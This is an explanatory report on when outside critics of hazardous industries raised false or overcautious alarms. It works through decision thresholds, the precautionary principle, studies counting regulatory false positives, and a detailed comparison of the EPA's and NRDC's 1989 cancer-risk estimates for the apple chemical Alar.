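# When outside critics of hazardous industries were wrong or overcautious

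## What it means for a warning to be wrong

Outside critics of an industry are people and groups who challenge its safety but work for neither the industry nor its regulator. They include university scientists, environmental and consumer groups, lawyers, and people who live near a plant. They can publish a study or risk estimate, campaign for a boycott or a new law, sue a company or the agency that licensed it, and take part in official hearings. In the United States, a person, group or state that joins a reactor licensing case as a party is called an intervenor. Critics can't close a factory or ban a product themselves, so whether anything changes depends on shoppers, judges, regulators and the company's managers.

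Many outside critics of hazardous industries were right. Senior public health scientists warned against lead in petrol in 1925, and according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* the industry then kept a virtual monopoly on research into leaded petrol until the 1970s. A false negative is a real hazard that a society misses, dismisses or leaves unregulated. A false alarm is the opposite error, a warning of a harm that good later evidence shows was absent or far smaller than claimed. People have accused several groups of raising false alarms: campaigners against Alar (a chemical sprayed on apples), opponents of nuclear power and of genetically modified crops, and the handful of people who feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. How fair each accusation is depends partly on the facts of the case and partly on what "wrong" means.

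### Hazard, exposure and risk

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defines a hazard as the potential to cause harm and a risk as the likelihood that harm will occur under specific conditions. Exposure connects the two. For a food contaminant, exposure depends on how much of it the food contains and how often people eat that food. EFSA's *Hazard vs. Risk* gives the example of a shark in the sea as a hazard and swimming with it as a risk.

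"This chemical causes cancer" may be true as a statement about a hazard even if the risk to someone who eats an apple a day is close to zero. A warning can be wrong about either the hazard or the risk. The warning about saccharin was wrong about the hazard. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener because experiments had linked it to bladder cancer in rats. Toxicologists later concluded that the mechanism in rats appears to be irrelevant in humans, and the label requirement was dropped.

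### Five kinds of error

Critics of the critics tend to use "scare" for everything they dislike. It covers at least five different mistakes:

- No hazard exists. Some British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine for fear of autism, and large studies then found no association between the two.
- The hazard is real but overstated. Alar is the standard example, with a campaign group's estimate of the cancer risk well above the US government's.
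- The risk is real but the replacement is worse, as when coal takes the place of a closed reactor.
- The remedy costs more than it saves. Asbestos causes cancer, but undisturbed asbestos in a school ceiling sheds few fibres, and stripping it out is expensive.
- The evidence is still unsettled but someone presents it as settled. In 2010 a 13-country study of mobile phones and brain cancer reported hints of extra risk among the heaviest users and biases that prevented a causal reading; one British newspaper told its readers that half an hour of use a day increases the risk.

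The distinctions matter because each kind of error must be judged on different evidence. Toxicology can show how harmful asbestos is, but it can't alone show whether removing it was worth the money. The errors can also overlap, since a single campaign may both overstate a hazard and push people towards a worse substitute.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, use a narrower definition. They count a case as a regulatory false positive if it meets two conditions: a government acted against a suspected risk, and later science gives at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They take the phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it starts at 67 percent. The MMR scare fails the first condition because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, but it was still a false alarm, and vaccination in Britain fell. A definition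 that requires government action therefore misses the harm done when frightened parents or nervous companies act on a warning. Hansen and Tickner also separate over-regulation from cases where the replacement was harmful, which they call risk-risk trade-offs. That is a defensible way to sort cases, though the distinction matters little to someone harmed by the replacement.

People can also be wrong to call a warning a false alarm. Showing that a product does not cause one type of cancer does not rule out others. The European Environment Agency warns against the common mistake of reading "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm" when nobody has done the research.

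### Bad judgement and bad luck

In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Experts believed that a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The expected epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans were vaccinated before reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, among the vaccinated led officials to suspend the programme. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

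Hansen and Tickner count the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme as a regulatory false positive, but they say that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, given the science of the day and the millions who might have died. The alarm came from government scientists, while outside critics, among them Ralph Nader's Health Research Group, called it overblown. It is fairer to criticise how officials used the information they had. One member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Programme scientists also carried on even though they knew that British researchers had injected six volunteers with the virus and seen only minor symptoms, in four of them.

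People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 percent of patients. The students knew the odds, which were the same whether the man lived or died, but they rated the decision 0.85 on average when he lived and −0.05 when he died.

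Twenty students is a tiny sample, and each saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger gap between success (1.81) and failure (0.45). The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Outside the laboratory, hindsight bias probably adds to it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. After a false alarm, both errors make the person who raised it look more foolish than they were.

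Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes can still be evidence about decisions in two ways. When nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some sign of a bad decision. The results of a series of similar decisions also help in estimating the odds, as repeated draws from an unfamiliar deck of cards would. One false alarm is therefore weak evidence against a campaign group, but thirty in a row, each presented as nearly certain, would be strong evidence that its estimates are unreliable.

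Overcaution means restricting an activity more than its expected harm justified, given what people knew at the time. It is an error of judgement, whereas a false alarm is an outcome, and either can occur without the other.

### How likely must the harm be?

A little algebra shows how far apart the two can come. Suppose a regulator must either restrict an activity or leave it alone, and the probability that the activity is harmful is p. Restricting a harmless activity costs C, which includes the foregone benefit, the gain lost when a useful technology stays off the market. Restricting a harmful one saves L, after subtracting the cost of the restriction. Measured against leaving things alone, the results are:

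| | Activity is harmless | Activity is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | −C | +L |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 |

On average, restriction yields pL − (1 − p)C. That is positive when pL > (1 − p)C, or, rearranged, when

p > C/(C + L).

If acting on a false warning costs 1 (C) and acting on a true one saves 9 (L), the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Of ten warnings that each have exactly a 10 percent chance of being true, nine will typically prove false, costing 9 in total, and one will prove true, saving 9. A regulator who acts on all ten breaks even, and comes out ahead if the probability is any higher. At this threshold, up to nine in ten of the warnings acted on can prove false without anyone having made an error of judgement.

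Doctors and weather forecasters use the same rule. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace the medical version to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who compared the net benefit B of treating a sick patient with the net harm H of treating a healthy one. Their threshold, 1/(1 + B/H), is C/(C + L) in other letters. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the forecasters' version to Aesop. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 are out $60. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf at a 10 percent chance of a wolf. (The $600 is the whole loss; net of the villagers' time the saving is $540, and 60/(60 + 540) gives the same answer.)

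The false alarm rate reaches nine in ten only if every warning has a 10 percent chance of being true, the threshold for issuing one. If the probabilities were instead spread evenly between 10 and 100 percent, the average warning would have a 55 percent chance of being true, and Roulston and Smith's formula would give a false alarm rate of 45 percent. Both figures assume that the probabilities are reliable, so they don't justify the false alarms of a critic who says 10 percent when the evidence supports 1 percent.

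The formula is also much simpler than any real dispute. The regulator has to estimate C and L. If L is 99 rather than 9, the threshold drops to 1 percent; if L is 1, it rises to 50 percent. When the feared loss is the whole Earth, as with colliders, the threshold falls almost to zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the probability is credible at all. The threshold also depends on values. In the version that Djulbegovic and colleagues propose, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has twice the threshold.

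The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that more burdensome precautions need stronger evidence, in a passage that the European Environment Agency reproduces. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little harm would follow if the suspicion were mistaken. He wanted fair evidence before replacing a suspect oil in a workplace, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they dislike at home.

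Restrictions often prevent only part of a loss. In the earlier example, the whole loss is 10 and the restriction costs 1. If the restriction prevents only half the loss, L is 5 − 1 = 4 and the threshold doubles to 20 percent. Substitutes can also do harm. If the restriction prevents the whole loss but the substitute does damage worth 2 whether or not the original was dangerous, C rises to 3, L falls to 7, and the threshold is 30 percent.

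There may also be better options than restricting or doing nothing. In the 1970s US regulators faced evidence that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form carcinogens in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, and no single substitute did everything they did. Rather than ban them, the Department of Agriculture in 1978 ordered lower doses combined with vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the carcinogens from forming. Hansen and Tickner report that nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens within a year of the start of monitoring.

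Waiting for evidence is another such option, and it can be worth more than acting at once. With C = 1, L = 9 and a 20 percent chance of harm, immediate restriction yields 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 on average. A regulator who could learn the truth first, and then restrict the activity only if it was harmful, would gain 1.8 on average. Waiting is therefore better as long as the expected damage in the meantime is below 0.8. That condition decided the argument over storing the flu vaccine, because the few officials who considered the idea feared that people would die before the doses reached them. In the 1957 pandemic, massive outbreaks had begun when only about a quarter of the doses had been given.

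### The precautionary principle

Critics who ask for action before proof usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof of harm is no reason to postpone protective action. The standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and to cost-effective measures. On that reading, the principle is compatible with the threshold, because it rejects only the requirement that p be close to 1 before anyone acts.

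Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 endorsed a strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this form "leads in no direction at all". Restricting a technology and doing nothing also create risks, so a rule against creating unproven risks forbids both, as well as the technology itself. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. They feel losses more keenly than forgone benefits, trust nature to be benign, and focus on vivid outcomes while neglecting how likely they are.

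The objection is a good one against the Wingspread statement, but it is weaker against milder versions of the precautionary principle. The European Environment Agency's definition calls for "an appropriate strength of scientific evidence" and for weighing the pros and cons of both action and inaction. Laws differ widely on what strength is appropriate, so two governments can reach opposite decisions from the same studies while each follows its own rules. The agency estimates that the "scientific suspicion of risk" sufficient under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law corresponds to a probability of 10 to 33 percent, while the "sufficient scientific evidence" that world trade rules require for a lasting health restriction corresponds to 65 to 90 percent.

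A deeper reason defenders of precaution distrust the threshold is that it requires a value for p. The European Environment Agency separates risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where the possible harms are known but their probabilities are not, and from ignorance, where nobody has thought of the harm. Before 1974, no one could have put a number on the damage that CFCs, a family of industrial gases, would do to the ozone layer. This limits the method, but regulators still have to decide. A regulator who bans a product with C = 1 and L = 9 is acting as though the chance of harm were above 10 percent, whether or not anyone has said so, and others can challenge that assumption more easily if it is stated.

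## Counting false alarms: how common they are

A regulator estimating p, the chance that a new warning is true, might start by counting how many past warnings were true. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, can't provide that count because it contains only false negatives. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for such examples themselves in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner later gave a fuller account of the search in the agency's second volume.

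### Eighty-eight accusations

The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. Most came from a few publications, and 28 entries cite the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997).

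They tested each case against their two conditions, that a government had acted and that there was later high confidence of no risk. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then for reviews by national ones such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They went through the journals only if they found neither. When expert panels disagreed, they normally did not call the case a false positive unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

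| Category | Cases | Test for inclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard, and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Hazard or exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The product carries some other risk | Hair dyes |
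| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk raises another | Nitrites in bacon |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | A government acted and the risk was not there | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. But their figure of four out of 88, or 5 percent, is the share of accusations of overreaction that passed their test. Their method could not measure the share of warnings that prove false.

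### The four that passed

The 1976 swine flu programme cost the federal government over $100 million, and state and local agencies another $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation, or probably about $100 million including legal and administrative costs. Guillain-Barré syndrome occurred in one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

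The total of roughly $224 million was small compared with the losses in earlier pandemics. Influenza killed about 70,000 Americans in 1957 and cost the economy $7 billion; in 1968 it killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its cost under the threshold rule if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6 percent using the 1957 figures, or 11 to 12 percent using those for 1968. These thresholds are rough because they ignore inflation and count the vaccine's harm to people only through the compensation they received.

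*Sweet Truth* (1984), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that the FDA's highest estimate for saccharin was in the low thousands of bladder cancers a year. To get that figure, the agency assumed that risk falls in proportion to the dose, from the large amounts fed to rats down to the small amounts in people's diets. It also assumed that humans are as susceptible as rats, and it used generous estimates of how much saccharin people consume.

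Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody in 1977 could have known that the cancer mechanism was specific to rats. That is fair, but there were soon good reasons to doubt the size of the estimate. A 1979 critique in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that only male rats had developed tumours. In five of six experiments in which rats first ate saccharin after weaning, none developed cancer. Hansen and Tickner do not estimate the cost of the warning label, but they suggest that the mistake had a benefit, because cheap saccharin had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners.

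Food irradiation, which uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill bacteria and pests, is an example of a forgone benefit. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and it approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s. By then, a WHO review had found irradiated food safe. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year.

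The last case, an unusual one, is southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that badly damaged the American corn harvest in 1970. The department responded with a plan to plant extra corn in 1971. The blight returned that year but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

None of the four is a clear example of outside critics being wrong about an industry. Government scientists raised the alarm about swine flu, and a government department raised the alarm about corn. The cases against saccharin and irradiation began with animal experiments, although consumer groups later campaigned against irradiated food. The study is therefore much better evidence on whether governments over-regulate than on whether campaigners exaggerate.

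### How the total moves

A case counts as a real risk if there is a hazard and some exposure to it, whatever the size of the risk. Some critics of regulation had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes, crops or health. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call that a real risk. But they would classify the case the same way even if a campaigner had predicted the death of forests across the whole country, which would have been badly wrong. A National Academies report similarly criticises sorting substances into carcinogens and non-carcinogens, because actual problems are seldom so clear-cut.

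In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that nobody had demonstrated any harm from many of the risks the study counted as real. He says the study accepted some very weak grounds for doing so, including the view that a company's actions had contaminated its own product, and statistical associations that might not be causal. He also says it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. He argues that such criteria could make false positives look rare even if they were common. Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same issue of the journal. In the later account, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the main finding.

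The unsettled group is the largest, and cases rarely leave it by being shown to be harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Still, the evidence on a few of the 32 has moved:

- Power lines have come close to an acquittal. Discover's *Annals of Amplification in Journalism* quotes the US National Academies' finding of "no conclusive and consistent evidence" that electric and magnetic fields in homes cause cancer, and Coda Story reports that there is still no confirmed link with cancer in children. A strict reader would answer that this falls short of high confidence in their safety.
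- Mobile phones remained in dispute in 2020, when a review alleged that they cause tumours, a claim that Skeptic criticised. In 2024 a review commissioned by the WHO concluded that they probably do not cause brain cancer.
- Teflon has gone the other way. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA, a chemical that manufacturers had long used to make it, as carcinogenic to humans.

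The unregulated alarms include one of the most damaging false alarms on the list. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine, bowel problems and autism. It relied on parents' or doctors' memories that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of vaccination. Ten of the 12 authors withdrew their support for that interpretation in 2004. Hansen and Tickner report that vaccination was recovering by then, and that a mumps outbreak in England and Wales was largely among young adults who had missed the programme. By 2008, however, measles was again spreading continuously in England and Wales.

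Companies, too, can respond to an alarm before any regulator does. The maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it in 1983 under pressure from lawsuits over birth defects, which later research did not bear out. That case is among the unregulated alarms, as is a claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Under this report's wider definition of a false alarm, all three belong in the count:

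| Rule for counting | Total | Share of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| A government acted, with high confidence today of no harm | 4 | 5% |
| Add MMR, Bendectin and coffee | 7 | 8% |
| Add power lines and mobile phones | 9 | 10% |
| Add all the other unsettled cases, as if every one were harmless | 39 | 44% |

The last row is an extreme, as Teflon shows. The remaining unregulated alarms can't all be counted as false either, because one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. Alar, which Hansen and Tickner class as a risk-risk trade-off, would add one more false alarm if its risk was far below what campaigners claimed. Any exaggerated alarms among the 28 real risks would also add to the count. A total of about ten seems easier to defend than four, but most of the 88 accusations of false alarm would still fail or remain unproven.

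### Wildavsky's scares and Mazur's warnings

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined much of the same material with his students and was far more sceptical of the critics. *But is it true?* (Wildavsky, 1995) covers subjects including cranberries, DDT, dioxin, asbestos, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming, and its chapter on asbestos and Alar is titled "No runs, no hits, all errors". Hansen and Tickner trace seven of their entries to the book and class five of them as real risks: acid rain, DDT, global warming, and the contaminated communities of Love Canal and Times Beach. The evidence since 1995 has gone heavily against the sceptics, at least on global warming.

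Wildavsky chose famous controversies, so his cases can't show how often less famous warnings were right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has the opposite bias. Its editors and advisers mostly picked harms that governments had been slow to stop, and they invited authors who had already studied those cases extensively. Both books may be accurate about every case and still give opposite impressions of how often critics are right.

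*True Warnings and False Alarms* (Mazur, 2004) used a better sample, because someone else had chosen the cases decades earlier, when it was still unclear whether many of the warnings were right. Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, took 31 public controversies over technology from a collection Edward Lawless had published in 1977. They dated from 1948 to 1971 and included thalidomide, asbestos, DDT and oral contraceptives. Mazur judged each warning in the light of later research and, according to a review in *Resources*, found that 18 were valid and 13, or 42 percent, were not.

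If acting on a false warning loses 1 unit and acting on a true one saves 9, as in the earlier example, a government that acted on all 31 warnings would have lost 13 units and saved 162. But with only 31 cases, the true share of false warnings could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 59 percent, even if the cases were a random sample.

Mazur also looked for early signs that might have told the true warnings from the false. The best sign was the source of the warning. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings that appeared in isolation were also more likely to be true than those that arrived amid other health alarms. The amount of news coverage made no difference, and warnings hyped by journalists or their sources were as likely to be valid as the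 rest.

These signs would have misled people about *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. Resources notes that Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and that her readers remembered recent alarms about cranberries and thalidomide. Alarms from scientific sources can also be wrong. In *Hyping Health Risks*, the cancer epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat criticises a 1993 study that linked DDT to breast cancer. Science News reports that the study came out just as women on Long Island were campaigning to find the cause of an apparent cluster of cases. This case fits Mazur's finding about alarms in a charged atmosphere, but one example is not enough to test it.

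### Why famous cases give no base rate

The base rate is the share of all warnings that prove false. Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive*, compares regulators' decisions with diagnostic tests, which helps show what a list of cases leaves out. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 products, 100 are dangerous. Critics warn about 80 of the dangerous products and mistakenly warn about 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Although they raise false alarms about only one in ten harmless products, 90 of their 170 warnings, or 53 percent, are false.

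Now suppose that 300 of the products are dangerous and the critics are just as accurate as before. They issue 240 true warnings and 70 false ones, so only 23 percent are false. The rate in one industry therefore may not hold in another, even if the critics are equally careful. Someone who collects 30 famous false alarms can't calculate either percentage from them, because both depend on the total number of warnings, which nobody has recorded.

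The cases also vary in breadth. Hansen and his co-authors count "pesticides" and "global warming" as one entry each among their 88, the same as electric blankets and asbestos in hair dryers. Second-hand smoke appears three times: lung cancer is classed as a real risk, hearing problems as unsettled, and breast cancer as a case where risk was defined too narrowly. Splitting "pesticides" into a hundred chemicals would change the percentages even with no new evidence about any of them.

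Lawless's collection avoids some of these problems, but his team chose its 45 cases from more than 200 identified episodes without following strict criteria. All 45 had reached the popular news and alarmed part of the public, so the collection leaves out warnings that everybody ignored, whether true or false, and hazards that a company quietly fixed after a private complaint. To estimate how common false alarms are, researchers would have to record warnings as people made them, including obscure ones, and decide in advance when and how to judge each.

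## How two estimates of the cancer risk from Alar came to differ

Whether the alarm over Alar was false depends on how large its cancer risk was, and two estimates published in February 1989 differed widely. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a lifetime of eating treated food would cause up to 45 extra cancers per million people. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, put the risk to preschool children at 240 per million.

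Alar was the Uniroyal Chemical Company's trade name for daminozide, a chemical that slows plant growth. Apple growers began spraying it on their trees in 1968 to stop the fruit dropping early, improve its colour and make it last longer in storage. Washing or peeling an apple does not remove daminozide. Most of the concern was about a related chemical, unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine (UDMH). Alar contained a little UDMH, and daminozide breaks down into more of it in the body and when sprayed apples are heated to make juice or sauce.

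Much of the writing about Alar comes from parties to the dispute. The American Council on Science and Health has long presented the warning as a baseless scare, while NRDC and another campaign group, the Environmental Working Group, defend it.

### The early mouse studies

In 1973 Bela Toth, of the Eppley Institute for Research in Cancer in Omaha, reported that UDMH caused tumours in the blood vessels, kidneys, livers and lungs of mice. In 1977 he reported a high rate of tumours from Alar itself. According to *The Great Apple Scare* (Kucewicz 2009), a history for the American Council, British reviewers later found that Toth had no control group running at the same time, kept poor records, and gave doses above the maximum tolerated dose. That is the most that animals can take without serious poisoning. Above it, cells die and the tissue replaces them, and the extra cell division can produce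 tumours that a small dose would not.

The EPA announced a special review of Alar in 1980 but did not start it until 1984. It proposed a ban in 1985. Its panel of outside scientists then concluded that the existing studies raised concerns but were not good enough to estimate the risk. The agency let growers keep using Alar, lowered the legal residue limit and ordered new cancer tests from Uniroyal. According to NRDC's *All About Alar*, Gerber had already stopped accepting treated apples for its baby food by 1986, and Mott's did the same for its juice.

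The first results of the new tests reached the EPA in January 1989. John Moore, then the agency's acting head, said they showed an "inescapable and direct correlation" between UDMH and life-threatening tumours in mice. On 1 February he announced that the EPA would move to cancel Alar's approval for use on food. The process would take about 18 months, and growers could still use Alar during that time.

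### From mouse tumours to a risk per million

Nobody had traced a single human cancer to Alar. Both organisations had to calculate the risk, and they started from its potency, the extra lifetime risk of cancer for each milligram of a chemical that a person takes in per kilogram of body weight per day. Researchers fit a curve to the tumour rates in heavily dosed mice and extend it down to the amounts that people eat. At that end it is usually close to a straight line, as in the FDA's saccharin estimate, and the rest is multiplication:

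lifetime risk = potency × daily dose

daily dose = food eaten per day × average residue ÷ body weight

The average residue depends on how much of the chemical remains in treated fruit and what share of the crop growers treat. Body weight matters because a small child who drinks as much apple juice as an adult gets a much larger dose per kilogram.

*Pesticide Residues in Food and Cancer Risk*, by Gold, Slone and colleagues, cites an EPA figure of 2.82 micrograms a day for the average American's intake of UDMH in 1988. For a 70-kilogram adult, that is a daily dose of about 0.00004 milligrams per kilogram. For that dose to cause 45 cancers per million, the potency must be about 1.1, since 1.1 × 0.00004 is 0.000044.

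The EPA regarded a lifetime cancer risk of up to one in a million as negligible, and its estimate for Alar was 45 in a million. But an American's lifetime risk of cancer from all causes was already about 25 percent, and the added risk would raise it to 25.0045 percent. The agency also described its estimate as an upper bound and said the true risk might be zero.

### Why NRDC's figure was higher

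NRDC's *Intolerable Risk* (1989) covered 23 farm chemicals, but its figure of 240 per million is for UDMH alone, in children who ate average amounts of treated food. It estimated 910 per million for heavy consumers. Moore wrote in EPA Journal's *Environmental Data* (1989) that NRDC attributed 90 percent of children's cancer risk from pesticides to Alar and UDMH. The risk from all the pesticides together would then be about 267 per million, so mistaking the UDMH figure for the total makes little difference.

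The calculations differed in several other ways:

| | NRDC | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from UDMH | 240 per million | 45 per million |
| People and period | Average preschooler, first six years of life | General population, 70 years |
| Source of the potency | Toth's studies | First results of Uniroyal's new mouse tests |
| Food survey | 1985, about 2,100 people | 1977–78, over 30,000 people |
| Age at exposure | Early doses count for more | A dose counts the same at any age |

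Moore called the potency value the "primary and greatest difference" between the two estimates. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University whose analysis Kucewicz summarises, put NRDC's value at ten times the EPA's. NRDC had little time to redo its calculation, because the EPA announced its estimate less than four weeks before NRDC published. But the scientific panel had rejected the older data at a public meeting in 1985.

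The choice of food survey mattered less. Fruit consumption was about 30 percent higher in the newer survey, which would raise the estimated dose by the same proportion. Moore objected that only 65 percent of participants completed the newer survey, compared with 95 percent for the older one. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, a contributor's defence of NRDC, replies that the 1985 figures were still the best available for what children were eating in 1989. Both objections are reasonable, since the newer survey was small and had many dropouts, and the older one, though large, was more than ten years old.

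NRDC also gave extra weight to exposure early in life, on the theory that a damaged cell in a child has more years to multiply. Critics answered that this theory applies to chemicals that damage genes, and that neither Alar nor UDMH had been shown to do so. The EPA's model made no such adjustment, although Moore pointed out that its lifetime average included the larger amounts children eat relative to their size.

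The headline figures understate how far apart the organisations were, because NRDC counted six years of exposure and the EPA counted 70. A fairer comparison uses the EPA's separate estimate for children, 8 per million from 18 months of exposure. Six years at that rate would come to 32 per million, against NRDC's 240. With a potency ten times lower, NRDC's method would have produced about 24. The two organisations would therefore have roughly agreed about the risk to small children if they had used the same potency, and nearly all of the gap came from their choice of mouse studies. Even 24 per million would have been well above the EPA's limit.

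Moore nevertheless wrote that NRDC's projections were up to 100 times higher than the agency's. The HuffPost contributor calls this a mistake, because 250 is only about five times 45. Moore may have been comparing the 910 per million for heavy consumers with the EPA's earlier figure of 9 per million for children. That ratio is about 100, but it compares heavy consumers over six years with ordinary children over 18 months.

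The lowest estimate came from California's Department of Food and Agriculture. It used the EPA's food survey and the newer cancer tests, but also took account of tests that had found no tumours, and it added a smaller safety factor for children than NRDC did. Kucewicz reports that its worst-case estimate was 2.6 per million and its estimate of the probable risk was 3.5 per *trillion*. These differ by a factor of about 740,000, far more than the gap between NRDC's and the EPA's estimates.

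### How many apples had Alar on them?

The EPA also made a mistake about exposure. It had told the public that growers used Alar on only about 4 percent of apples, but in May 1989 it admitted that the true figure for the previous year might be as high as 15 percent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* reported. If the estimate of 45 per million was proportional to the 4 percent figure, the correction would raise it to about 170 per million. If the agency had instead used residues measured in food from ordinary shops, the estimate would not change, because those samples already include both treated and untreated apples.

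Independent tests found Alar even more often. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, detected it in 55 percent of the raw apples and three-quarters of the apple juice it tested. According to HuffPost's contributor, the government's standard test could not measure Alar below 500 parts per billion. Finding traces in half of all apples with a sensitive test does not show that half carry a worrying dose, but parents who had heard "5 percent or less" from officials had good reason to feel misled.

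### The broadcast and the boycott

On 26 February 1989, the evening before NRDC released its report, about 40 million people watched a segment about Alar on the CBS news programme *60 Minutes*. The segment showed an apple with a skull and crossbones on it. The reporter, Ed Bradley, began by calling Alar "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply".

That was wrong if "potent" has its usual meaning in toxicology. For many chemicals, Gold and colleagues list the daily dose that gives tumours to half of the test animals that would otherwise have had none. That dose is 3.96 milligrams per kilogram for UDMH in mice and 0.0032 for aflatoxin in rats. Aflatoxin, a mould toxin that Americans also eat in small amounts, is therefore over a thousand times more potent. Among the chemicals it studied, NRDC had ranked UDMH first for cancer risk to children, not for potency.

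CBS also narrowed the story. NRDC's warnings about pesticides that harm the nervous system, and its criticism of the government's slow procedure for removing old chemicals, disappeared from view. In Holmes (1989), an apple industry representative complained that the producer had given the impression that the programme would attack the EPA and mention apples only in passing.

NRDC still bears some responsibility for the coverage. Its public relations firm, Fenton Communications, had negotiated the exclusive with CBS. David Fenton later wrote in a memo that the aim was to repeat the message so often that ordinary consumers "could not avoid hearing it". Press conferences in 13 cities followed the broadcast, and the actress Meryl Streep became the public face of a new group, Mothers and Others for Pesticide Limits.

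School districts in Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta and other cities stopped serving apples. In mid-March three federal agencies urged them to start again, but the EPA had helped to cause the alarm. Flax (1989), in *As Bans Widen, U.S. Agencies Say Apples Pose Little Threat to Young*, reports that New York City, with nearly a million pupils, decided to stop ordering apples in early February, after the EPA's announcement and before the broadcast. A city official asked whether the agencies had been wrong about a serious cancer risk or he had misunderstood its seriousness. The EPA's position was consistent. It considered a lifetime risk of 45 per million too high, but the risk to the general population from another 18 months of exposure was only 0.8 per million. It had not explained this well, and Moore later called the episode a "strategic failure of risk communication".

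The industry's reassurances were no better. A spokeswoman for the International Apple Institute said that people would have to eat 28,000 pounds of apples a day for 70 years to reach the exposures that environmentalists were talking about. Such comparisons are reassuring only if any dose below the one given to mice is safe, which a high-dose experiment cannot show. The EPA told *60 Minutes* that NRDC had overstated the risk and the apple industry had understated it.

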